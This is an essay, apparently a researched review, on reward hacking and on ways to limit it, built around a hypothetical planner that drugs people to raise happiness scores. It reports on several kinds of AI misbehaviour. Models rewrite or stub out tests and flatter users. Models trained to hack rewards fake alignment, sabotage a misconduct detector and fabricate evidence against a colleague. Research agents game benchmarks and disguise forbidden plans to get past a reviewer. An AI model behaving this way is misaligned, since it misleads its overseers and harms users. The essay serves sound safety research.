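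The trial with users was a particularly poor check on this fault because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The update had trained the model partly on the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in it. The testers' unease was more informative because they judged the model against a description of how it should behave.

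By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

The episode is stronger evidence than the simulations because real people supplied the feedback and used the product. The cause is less certain, though, because OpenAI says only that the changes *may* have contributed, and it has published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up signal. There is also no sign that the model singled out vulnerable users, as the one in the simulations did. It flattered so many people that the problem became obvious within days. A more selective model might have stayed in use longer.

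### Drugs for language models

In 2026, researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety reversed the roles in the drugging example. They did the optimising, and language models answered the questions about happiness. Their paper *AI Wellbeing* calls the results "AI drugs", or *euphorics*, meaning inputs that raise a model's expressed preferences as far as possible.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Iwan Williams, 2026) explains how the researchers obtained a score. They put transcripts of two conversations into a model's input, formatted to look as if the model had taken part in both. Then they asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad", and the model had to answer A or B. They did this with 56 models and used each one's choices to work out a score for every experience.

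Each experience gets an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. In the standard version of this method, the probability that the model prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. If A averages 1.5, B averages 0.5 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time.

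The researchers then looked for inputs that would score as high as possible. They used reinforcement learning to produce text, and they also made images and *soft prompts*, which are strings of numbers that go into the model in place of words. One text describes sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand, and ends in a run of words such as "safe", "loved" and "content".

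The images look quite different. A colour image 256 pixels on a side contains 196,608 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. With access to the model's internals, a computer can work out whether slightly increasing each number would raise or lower the score. It then changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the calculation. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, describes 500 rounds of this, starting from random noise. It also reports that in one model the score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural picture after around 75 rounds and levelled off near 4.5.

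The finished images still look like noise to people, although the models describe them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces or a smiling woman with a laughing baby. The procedure doesn't reward shapes that people can recognise, and a model can respond strongly to thousands of tiny changes that mean nothing to people. If each of the 196,608 numbers in an image changes by 0.01, and each change adds 0.00001 to the score, the total gain is nearly 2 points.

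This is relevant to the old dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky about smiley-faces. Hibbard was right that a network can learn to tell real faces from drawings. But a network that classifies ordinary pictures well may still label static as a smiling woman, if someone has searched for static that has this effect.

Several other measures rose along with the stated preferences. According to *AI "Euphorics" Experiments*, models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a scale of 1 to 7, and their open-ended writing became more cheerful. In another test, three models chose among four unlabelled options over 100 rounds and saw an image after each choice. They chose the option that led to euphoric images 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. The images did not noticeably reduce performance on standard tests of ability, so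 the models were not simply confused.

The researchers had optimised only the choices between A and B, so the Center for AI Safety takes the shift in self-reports as evidence that the measures reflect a common factor. That is a reasonable inference, but the factor could be fairly shallow. If an image makes a model process its input as a picture of smiling families, the model will probably prefer it, write more cheerfully after it and give a higher happiness rating. All three measures would then rise because the model had processed the noise as something pleasant.

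### Preferring a pleasant afternoon to a life

The most quoted result is that models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life, in settings that the Center for AI Safety itself describes as contrived. Its *New Research on AI Wellbeing* also reports that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer. In the image study, the models ranked 644 written descriptions and 30 images together, and placed the euphoric images above at least 97 per cent of the descriptions, including one of the end of world hunger.

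No life depended on any of these answers. A model that chose a description of a pleasant afternoon over a description of a rescue did so by producing one letter, and it might act quite differently if it could really rescue someone. The wording may matter too. A person asked which of two experiences made her happier might honestly choose an afternoon with her family over news of a stranger's rescue, without thinking the afternoon was more important.

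There is modest evidence of effects beyond rankings. In *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, researchers offered models euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests. Compliance rose, usually by no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases by less than 5, so the images rarely overrode safety training.

*AI Wellbeing* does not settle whether any model feels pleasure, and its conference abstract describes current systems as "not necessarily conscious". Iwan Williams argues that the evidence does not establish even *functional* pleasure, a state that plays the same part in thought and behaviour as pleasure, whether or not anyone feels it. A model might have consistent preferences or judge some events to be good without being in a pleasant state itself. It might also represent a character's feelings without sharing them, as an actor playing a wounded soldier keeps track of the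 soldier's pain without suffering it.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised a similar doubt about the study in comments to Gioino for *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (2026). He thought the models might be expressing real feelings or representing what a helpful assistant would feel, and that it was too early to be highly confident in either view. The researchers nonetheless advise caution about making *dysphorics*, the inputs that minimise the same score, in case the feelings are real.

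For the drugging argument, these questions matter less than where the optimum lies. The best natural pictures scored well, but a search that could change every pixel ended with static that scored far higher. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law in a system that answers questions about its own happiness. If a designer had meant the score to measure pleasant or worthwhile conversations, the highest-scoring input would have contained no conversation.

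The method would be hard to use on people. The researchers could calculate how every pixel affected the score, and nobody can do that with a human brain. An image made for one model had little or no effect on another, so a stimulus that worked on one person might not work on the next. A machine could use trial and error on people, as reinforcement learning did with the texts, but it would need many more attempts and someone would probably notice.

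### Would it help to ask later?

A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer within seconds of reading it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such ratings are a reasonable objective for summaries or computer code but a poor one for advice about relationships or hard decisions. They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users could also decide whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them like a coach, and they could always overrule it.

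The proposal rests partly on two lines of research with people. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that doing so does not improve their well-being. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic models make people more dependent on them and less inclined to act for others' benefit. These results support the claim that people can welcome advice that does them no good. They do not show that training for long-term well-being would work better, and Anderson and colleagues report no test of a model trained that way.

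Such training would be difficult because the information arrives late. If an assistant gives someone 200 answers in a month and she then reports that she regrets a decision, her report does not show which answers led to the regret. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to get more usable signals. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. Another is to train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The one that takes the most resources is to collect the actual outcomes and compare whole conversations.

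The predictions can guide training without changing its goal, if developers use them correctly. After each answer, the assistant receives the new prediction minus the old one as a bonus. If the predictions are 5, 7 and 6, followed by a final value that developers set to zero, the bonuses are +2, −1 and −6, which add up to −5. The bonuses add up to −5 in every conversation that starts at 5, so they cannot make one complete conversation rank above another. They only give the assistant earlier feedback on which answers were promising. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, this method does not help specify the goal. If the final survey is a bad measure of well-being, the assistant will learn to pursue that bad measure more efficiently.

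A later survey would still catch many of the failures in this section:

| Strategy | Rating at once | Rating a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Give honest but unwelcome advice | Low | High, if the advice was good |
| Claim that a failed booking succeeded | High | Low, once the traveller finds no ticket |
| Encourage someone to take drugs again | High | Probably low |
| Persuade someone that a bad decision was a good one | High | High |
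| Give someone a pleasant drug that lasts a year | High | High |

A longer horizon helps if people discover the harm before they are surveyed. It doesn't help if they never recognise the harm, or if a drug is still working when they answer. It may also give an assistant more reason to seek lasting influence, because changing what someone will believe next month can greatly increase a reward given then but adds little to one given today.

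Williams and colleagues cite earlier arguments that manipulation would be worst in systems trained over long horizons. They tried conversations of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two steps. But training was unstable at that length, so the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

Some people also never answer delayed surveys. An assistant could raise its score by discouraging unhappy users from answering, which has the same effect as leaving them out of a national sample.

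Ruan and colleagues propose combining people's own reports with records of their behaviour and circumstances, without letting gains in one area cancel serious losses in another. Such a rule could stop the drugging plan if it counted health and freedom separately, because no amount of reported happiness would make up for losing them. The combined measure would also be harder to game than one survey question. But they have not tested their framework in a field trial, and they say it is not ready to be used by itself as a reward function for AI.

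In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also want AI systems to promote human flourishing, but they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. They would build in consent, which a happiness survey leaves out, by letting people and communities decide what the system should aim for, including whether it should challenge them at all.

Letting people choose a mode protects them only if the system doesn't influence their choice to raise its score. Anderson and colleagues recognise a mild version of this problem, in which default settings and labels can steer users even when a mode is optional. An assistant rewarded for long-term outcomes would also have a reason to keep people in that mode and discourage them from overruling it.

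## Can the loopholes be closed one at a time?

Designers could remove drugging from the list of permitted actions, or subtract so many points for it that it could never score highest. Either rule would prevent drugging, but the system would then adopt the highest-scoring plan that remained.

The table extends the earlier illustration with some new, invented scores. It assumes that the system cannot edit the records.

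| Latest rule | Best plan still allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Put a known drug in the water | 9.5 |
| No drug on the official list | Put a new compound in the water | 9.4 |
| No mood-altering substances | Implant electrodes | 9.3 |
| No interference with the brain | Threaten people who give low answers | 9.0 |
| No threats | Leave the unhappiest fifth out of the survey | 7.6 |
| No changes to the sample | Improve public services | 7.4 |

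Five rules are enough here because only five bad plans score higher than the public services. Suppose instead that there were 1,000 such plans, with scores spread evenly between 7.4 and 9.5, and the designers banned 990 of them without knowing which scored highest. The best of the remaining ten would still score about 9.3 on average, so banning 99 per cent of the harmful plans would lower the winning score by only about 0.2 points.

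### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky calls this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. A ban removes one option and leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. The next-best option is often very similar to the banned one, because whatever made the banned option score well usually makes similar options score well too. In the same way, when a government bans a recreational drug, sellers switch to a close chemical relative that the law doesn't name.

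Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a machine whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It turns to cocaine, and then to research on a drug that isn't on any list. The programmers penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After the programmers penalise the campaign too, the machine goes back to helping with the rubbish. It causes no more trouble until it is capable enough to resist correction, when it finds a way to make human brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

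As in the case of Bostrom's project sponsor, a weaker machine's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. The designers would therefore have to test again after every increase in capability. The conditions in Arbital's story are favourable to them, because until the final step they notice every plan in time and can still change the machine's goal.

Arbital lists three conditions for the problem to arise. The machine must search for whatever achieves its goal, its possible actions must be too complicated for anyone to survey, and its designers must lack an exact description of what they want. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight amounts to the same move. Chess has too many positions to check, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so a chess program doesn't need a growing list of forbidden positions.

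A planner trying to make a nation happy meets all three conditions. Arbital therefore recommends limiting such a system to kinds of strategy that people have approved, rather than allowing everything they have not banned. That would rule out strategies nobody had thought of, including good policies as well as drugs.

In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the reasoning but doubted that anyone would need it. He thought maximising something and adding penalties for the bad solutions was so plainly hopeless that reasonable people would not build such a system. I think he was half right, because developers don't write down a formula for happiness and patch it, but they do train models on imperfect scores and repair the loopholes they find.

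### Repairing the tests

Researchers can use coding tasks to test how well such repairs work, because they can count how often a model cheats. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, though their instructions didn't suggest it.

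Both models tried rewriting the tests from the start, but their own programs could not pass the checks they wrote. They earned little reward and went back to trying to solve the problems, which were mostly too hard for them. After about 25 training steps they returned to cheating with a simpler trick, replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards training, the models returned to cheating sooner.

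Wu and Tang then compared several remedies. They measured cheating on new problems when the tests could be rewritten, and honest ability when the tests were locked.

| Training | Phi: cheated | Phi: solved honestly | Llama: cheated | Llama: solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests open, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Tests open, signs of shortcuts removed from the model's activity as it writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
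| Tests open, penalty from a model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Tests open, reward cut for signs of shortcuts | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests locked | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Locking the tests worked best by a wide margin. A model that could not rewrite them during training rarely did so later, when it could. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their method, and they left the tests open only to study cheating. But developers can close only the loopholes they know about, and they cannot keep a happiness planner from influencing the people who answer the survey, because it has to affect their lives to improve them.

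Developers can also make a task harder to cheat on by hiding some of the tests, so that a program that only reproduces the visible answers will fail. This worked well in ImpossibleBench but somewhat reduced honest performance, and GPT-5.6 Sol later found a way to reveal secret tests. A secret second happiness survey would help less, because drugged people would score high on it too. The hidden check would have to measure something the drug doesn't improve, such as how many people can still do their jobs.

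### Judging the purpose

The judge in Wu and Tang's comparison was another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, used to check whether each attempt appeared to exploit the evaluator. Its prompt described no particular trick, so a judge like this needs no separate ban for each exploit, and it would presumably flag an open plan to drug the water. Even so, Phi still cheated on nearly a third of the test problems. More worryingly, when a model was trained on user feedback with a judge's veto, it learned to steer users in ways the judge let through.

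Wu and Tang's own remedy is to look for signs of cheating in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker was taking a shortcut. In one pair, the speaker plans to raise the scores on a satisfaction survey, in the first sentence by priming participants with positive framing and in the second by giving them a good experience. Wu and Tang averaged the difference in activations over 60 of these pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, d. An attempt with activations h has a shortcut score of h · d, which is higher the further h points in the direction of d. When one program cheated and another did not, the cheating one scored higher about 97 per cent of the time, although none of the sentences was about programming.

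During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds the group's average. In the more successful version of the method, if z is positive, the reward r becomes

r × (1 − α / (1 + e^(−z))),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points before the penalty. If z is 1 and α is 1, it keeps 0.94 points, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. If α is 2, it gets −1.6. In fact, any attempt with an above-average shortcut score then ends up with a negative reward. This probably explains why Phi cheated 84 per cent of the time when α was 1 and 24.9 per cent when α was 2, with little further improvement above that.

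The method beat the judge in both models, and it reduced cheating from 79 to 18 per cent in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. But all the models were small, and the experiments covered only one kind of exploit. The method also depends on the model representing its plan internally as a shortcut. In the user-feedback experiments, a model that gave harmful advice nearly always justified it as good for the user. If a happiness planner represented sedation as a form of care, its shortcut score might be low.

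### Several measures at once

Developers can also train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that an exploit works only if every model scores it highly. If each of five models has a one in ten chance of wrongly scoring an exploit highly, and their errors are independent, all five will do so one time in 100,000. But models trained on the same people's ratings will probably share some errors. If shared errors lead all five to score 2 per cent of exploits highly, a planner that examines 1,000 exploits will find about 20 that work.

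*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) combined test results on a similar principle. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each fault they wanted to correct, and calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score their training had closed on each one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero, so a method scored above zero only if it improved every benchmark. When they optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

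Combining five happiness surveys would do little to prevent drugging, because a drug that raises one would raise them all. The designers would need different kinds of measure, as Ruan and colleagues proposed.

### When cheating spreads

A loophole can do harm even if developers close it before they release the model, because the model may already have learned other harmful behavior from exploiting it. Anthropic reported evidence of this in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the company gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When researchers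 asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct.

Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming tasks. Its misconduct goes beyond that in Anthropic's earlier study of flattery and tampering, where each kind was at least a way of raising a score.

Replications have given mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. Among models whose instructions hinted at the exploits, the highest average misconduct rate was 6.4 per cent. Much of this came from one test, in which a model assisting traders could fabricate evidence against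 a human colleague to increase its own role. It did this in 27 per cent of trials, compared with a misconduct rate of 1.2 per cent on general questions. The largest model tested showed little increase in misconduct. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another case in which cheating did not lead to serious misconduct.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, saw a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, which they trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. They scored misconduct from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including the test with the human colleague. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misconduct rose as models learned to cheat and did not rise in runs where they never learned. Patching the exploits before training also prevented the rise, which is another reason to harden the environment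 where possible.

Applied to the drugging example, these results suggest that a planner that learned to game a survey in training might become more likely to deceive people or harm them in other ways. The evidence doesn't show how large this change would be.

### Permission to cheat

Developers will not find every exploit before training starts. To limit the damage from those they miss, they can use *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. In one version, Jose and Stastny told the models that their only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. In Anthropic's experiments, according to The Decoder, strict warnings led to far more misconduct than permission did. Anthropic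 says it uses inoculation when it trains Claude.

The theory is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to cheat in general, but cheating with permission does not, because the model is only following instructions. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea by training models on examples instead of letting them find exploits themselves. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. The researchers tried four instructions, such as a request for code that would work only on the given test. They added the instruction to every example and removed it after training. The resulting models cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same programs without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before training, perhaps because it had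 learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better when used during training. This fits the explanation that, when an instruction already makes the model cheat, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

Small changes in wording can make a large difference. In an experiment on sycophancy, telling the model to *behave* as if the user's solution was correct reduced unwarranted agreement much more than telling it to *respond* as if the solution was correct. Developers also need to know which behaviour to describe, a weakness the method shares with explicit bans. Anthropic adds that longer training sometimes reduced the benefit. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when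 someone asked it to.

Inoculated models can also keep the bad behaviour and show it only under certain prompts. Daniel Tan and colleagues, in a concurrent paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that inoculated models behaved well by default, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought out the misconduct. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that innocent instructions, including some that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt, could do the same if they resembled it in form. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method.

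The same study shows how easily ordinary tests can miss such a problem. In a separate experiment without inoculation, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. The model gave bad answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when it was instructed to format its answers as code.

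Not everyone has found that inoculation helps. In the UK replication, a prompt that openly asked the model to hack produced the highest average misconduct, although Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed with a reader that the results were too noisy to support much of a conclusion. Jose and Stastny also tried teaching models in advance that reward hacking was acceptable, using about 56,000 artificial documents. The models then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, which was worse than without the documents. A model's statements about a rule are therefore poor evidence of how later training will change the model.

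Inoculation would not stop a happiness planner from drugging a simulated population during training, because it permits the drugging. The hope is that the planner would not go on to drug real people, or learn to lie and sabotage. I would be reluctant to rely on this, since the planner's real instructions would probably resemble its training instructions, and such resemblance triggered misconduct in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

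### Automating the repairs

If developers have to repair faults one at a time, AI agents could speed up the work. Chen and colleagues tested this with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They assigned five agents to each of ten known faults, including reward hacking, sycophancy, deception and power seeking, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each fault completely hidden.

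The leading method for each of the ten faults improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, each working on one fault for up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the humans could not. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, so it probably overstates how good the method was.

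In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought it to 65 per cent on an alignment audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

Some of the agents cheated too, and the researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 was a method that the study reported as its best.

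Chen and colleagues warn that their approach needs a benchmark for each fault, so it cannot deal with faults nobody has described. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that research by AI agents could also contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Drugging is a familiar example, so researchers could easily write a benchmark for it, and agents might well train a planner to avoid drugging people. But they would have no benchmark for the planner's next-ranked plan unless somebody had already thought of that plan.

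## Does it help to keep the system close to ordinary behaviour?

Designers cannot list every harmful plan in advance, but they may not need to if the system's choices stay close to those of ordinary planners. Ordinary planners almost never drug a population, so the system will almost never do it either, even if nobody thought to forbid it. Related proposals limit how much the system may change the world. Both approaches sacrifice some performance to reduce surprises.

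### Stopping at a good enough score

The simplest way to weaken the search is to let the system stop once it reaches an acceptable score. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. Suppose the designers ask for an average reported happiness of 7.3. In the earlier illustration, both the best public services and the drug would reach that figure, so the choice between them would depend on something else, such as which plan the system finds first.

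If the public services have an 80 per cent chance of reaching a target of 7.3 and the drug has a 99 per cent chance, a satisficer that maximises its chance of meeting the target will choose the drug. Raising the target to 8 makes the problem worse, because the public services then fall short of it.

A satisficer might also build a maximiser, a more dangerous system, to do its job. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarises work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, points out that this can be a very effective way to reach a target. The maximiser would then be the machine that drugged people.

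### Quantilizers

Taylor's alternative is the *quantilizer*, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. It needs a score and a *base distribution*, D, which gives the probability D(a) that an ordinary planner would take each action a. It also needs a number q between 0 and 1. The system then does three things:

1. It ranks the possible actions by expected score.
2. It keeps the best-scoring actions until their combined probability under D is q.
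3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

The table applies this to five invented plans. If a plan straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability, as with the wage subsidies when q is 0.1.

| Plan | Score | Ordinary planners | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug people | 9.5 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Best public services | 7.4 | 2% | 20% | 99.99% |
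| Wage subsidies | 7.2 | 10% | 79.999% | 0 |
| New parks | 7.0 | 38% | 0 | 0 |
| No change | 6.8 | about 50% | 0 | 0 |

With q at 0.01, the quantilizer nearly always chooses the best public services, which ordinary planners choose only one time in 50. A maximiser would choose the drug every time. So would a quantilizer with q at one in a million, because the drug alone would make up the whole top fraction of options it chooses from.

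The safety guarantee follows from the third step. The quantilizer takes each action it keeps with probability at most D(a)/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution D. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm done by action a. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most the sum of D(a) × c(a)/q, which is 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. The designers don't need to know what c is, so the limit covers harms they have never considered.

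A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. It raises the probability of the best-scoring actions to that limit until the probabilities add up to one.

In the example, ordinary planners would drug people one time in a million, so for any single decision, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would do it at most one time in 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, that limit allows one expected occurrence. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one is up to 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for ordinary planners. A system that made 27 such decisions a day would reach 10,000 in about a year.

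### What the guarantee is worth

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when a quantilizer offers the best guarantee available. It treats true performance as the score plus a hidden part that the score misses, and assumes that the hidden loss in human demonstrations averages no more than k. This assumption could hold because a person who writes a poor score might still avoid the worst mistakes when demonstrating the task. If the hidden part can only lower performance, a quantilizer that samples from the top-scoring fraction q of demonstrated actions has a true performance of at least its expected score minus k/q.

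For the five plans above, that gives these guaranteed values:

| k | Copy ordinary planners (q = 1) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.93 | 7.23 | 7.30 |
| 0.01 | 6.92 | 7.14 | 6.40 |
| 0.1 | 6.83 | 6.24 | −2.60 |

If drugging the population did 1,000 points of hidden harm and the other plans did none, k would be 0.001 and the smallest q would be best. If ordinary planning did a hundred times as much hidden harm, copying the planners would be better. The designers have to choose q without knowing k, since k measures harm they left out of the score.

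The guarantee disappears if plans can also have large hidden benefits. Hospitals and roads harm some people and help many more, and a quantilizer may multiply the harms while discarding the plans that supplied the benefits. Carey proves that if hidden losses and benefits are both unlimited, only copying the demonstrations has any guarantee. If only the benefits are unlimited, either maximising or copying has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

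He also tested the idea in three modified video games and simulations. In one, a car was meant to climb out of a valley but earned points for staying to the right. In another, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but earned points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player could run up points in a way the designers did not want, by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring share of human demonstrations.

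The maximisers gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. The results against plain imitation were much weaker. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but larger values of q hardly helped, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" overstates these results. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, but the method did better in hopping.

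*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analysed a related agent that wanders until it has visited every state, then settles in a randomly chosen state with a high observed reward. If only a small fraction of states have a falsely inflated reward, the agent will probably settle in a good one. But a system that applied this design to a nation would have to try drugging people once to observe the result.

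### Ordinary behaviour can be bad

A quantilizer gives little protection against harmful plans that ordinary planners often choose, though it is much better at preventing bizarre ones. For instance, leaving the unhappiest fifth of people out of the survey would raise the happiness score more than the best public services would. If officials do this one time in 100, a quantilizer with q set to 0.01 will do it almost every time.

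*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the safe case to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of past governments could supply one, but they include wars and forced sterilisations as well as the building of parks. Designers could remove the worst examples, but they would then again have to identify harmful plans themselves.

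Small choices can also add up, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a planner makes 20 purchasing and delivery decisions, each with two ordinary options that officials choose equally often, and exactly one sequence of choices puts a sedative in the water. Officials would produce that sequence by accident about one time in a million. A quantilizer with q at one half, which sounds extremely cautious, can take its preferred option every time, so it will produce the sequence with certainty if it looks ahead to the survey result. It can at most double the probability of each choice, but over 20 choices it can multiply the probability of the whole sequence by 2²⁰, or about a million.

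The designers can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, so that the 1/q limit applies to everything the system does. Each decision then improves much less, because a plan in the top 1 per cent overall may contain many mediocre steps.

A quantilizer's performance is limited. If ordinary planners would devise an outstanding programme one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would choose it at most one time in ten million. Its operators would be tempted to lower q a little whenever the results disappoint, and each reduction allows more harm.

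*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules that tend to seek power. It assumes a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely. The result is a reason not to use a uniform base, but it is weaker evidence about a base drawn from human behaviour, in which seizing power is rare.

### Best-of-n sampling

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but language-model developers use something very similar. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, with the model's ordinary answers as the base distribution. No answer can become more than n times as likely as it was in that distribution, so best-of-100 has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q at 0.01. The quantilizer moves further from the base distribution, with a KL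 divergence of ln(1/q), or 4.6, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100.

Developers increase n to get better answers, but raising it too far can make the answers worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n grew. When the paper's method lowered the estimated reward of unfamiliar answers, accuracy kept rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the turning point as the best setting for n, because selecting harder beyond it distorts the output without improving the true reward.

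*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N in which drawing more samples does not loosen the limit on how far the system can depart from the base model. The system draws N answers and picks one at random from the top N/M, where M stays fixed. With many samples, this is in effect a quantilizer with q equal to 1/M. If the base model proposes drugging one time in a million, best-of-10,000 chooses it about 1 per cent of the time. Picking at random from the top 100 of the 10,000 answers reduces that to one in 10,000, because drugging must first appear among the answers and then be picked from the 100.

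They prove that more samples cannot make this variant perform worse, but they measure performance by *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which its answer has a higher true reward than the base model's. Win rate ignores the size of a loss, so a proposal to drug the country counts the same as a clumsy sentence. It is therefore a better measure for chatbots' essays than for decisions in which one mistake can outweigh thousands of successes.

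### The penalty used in RLHF

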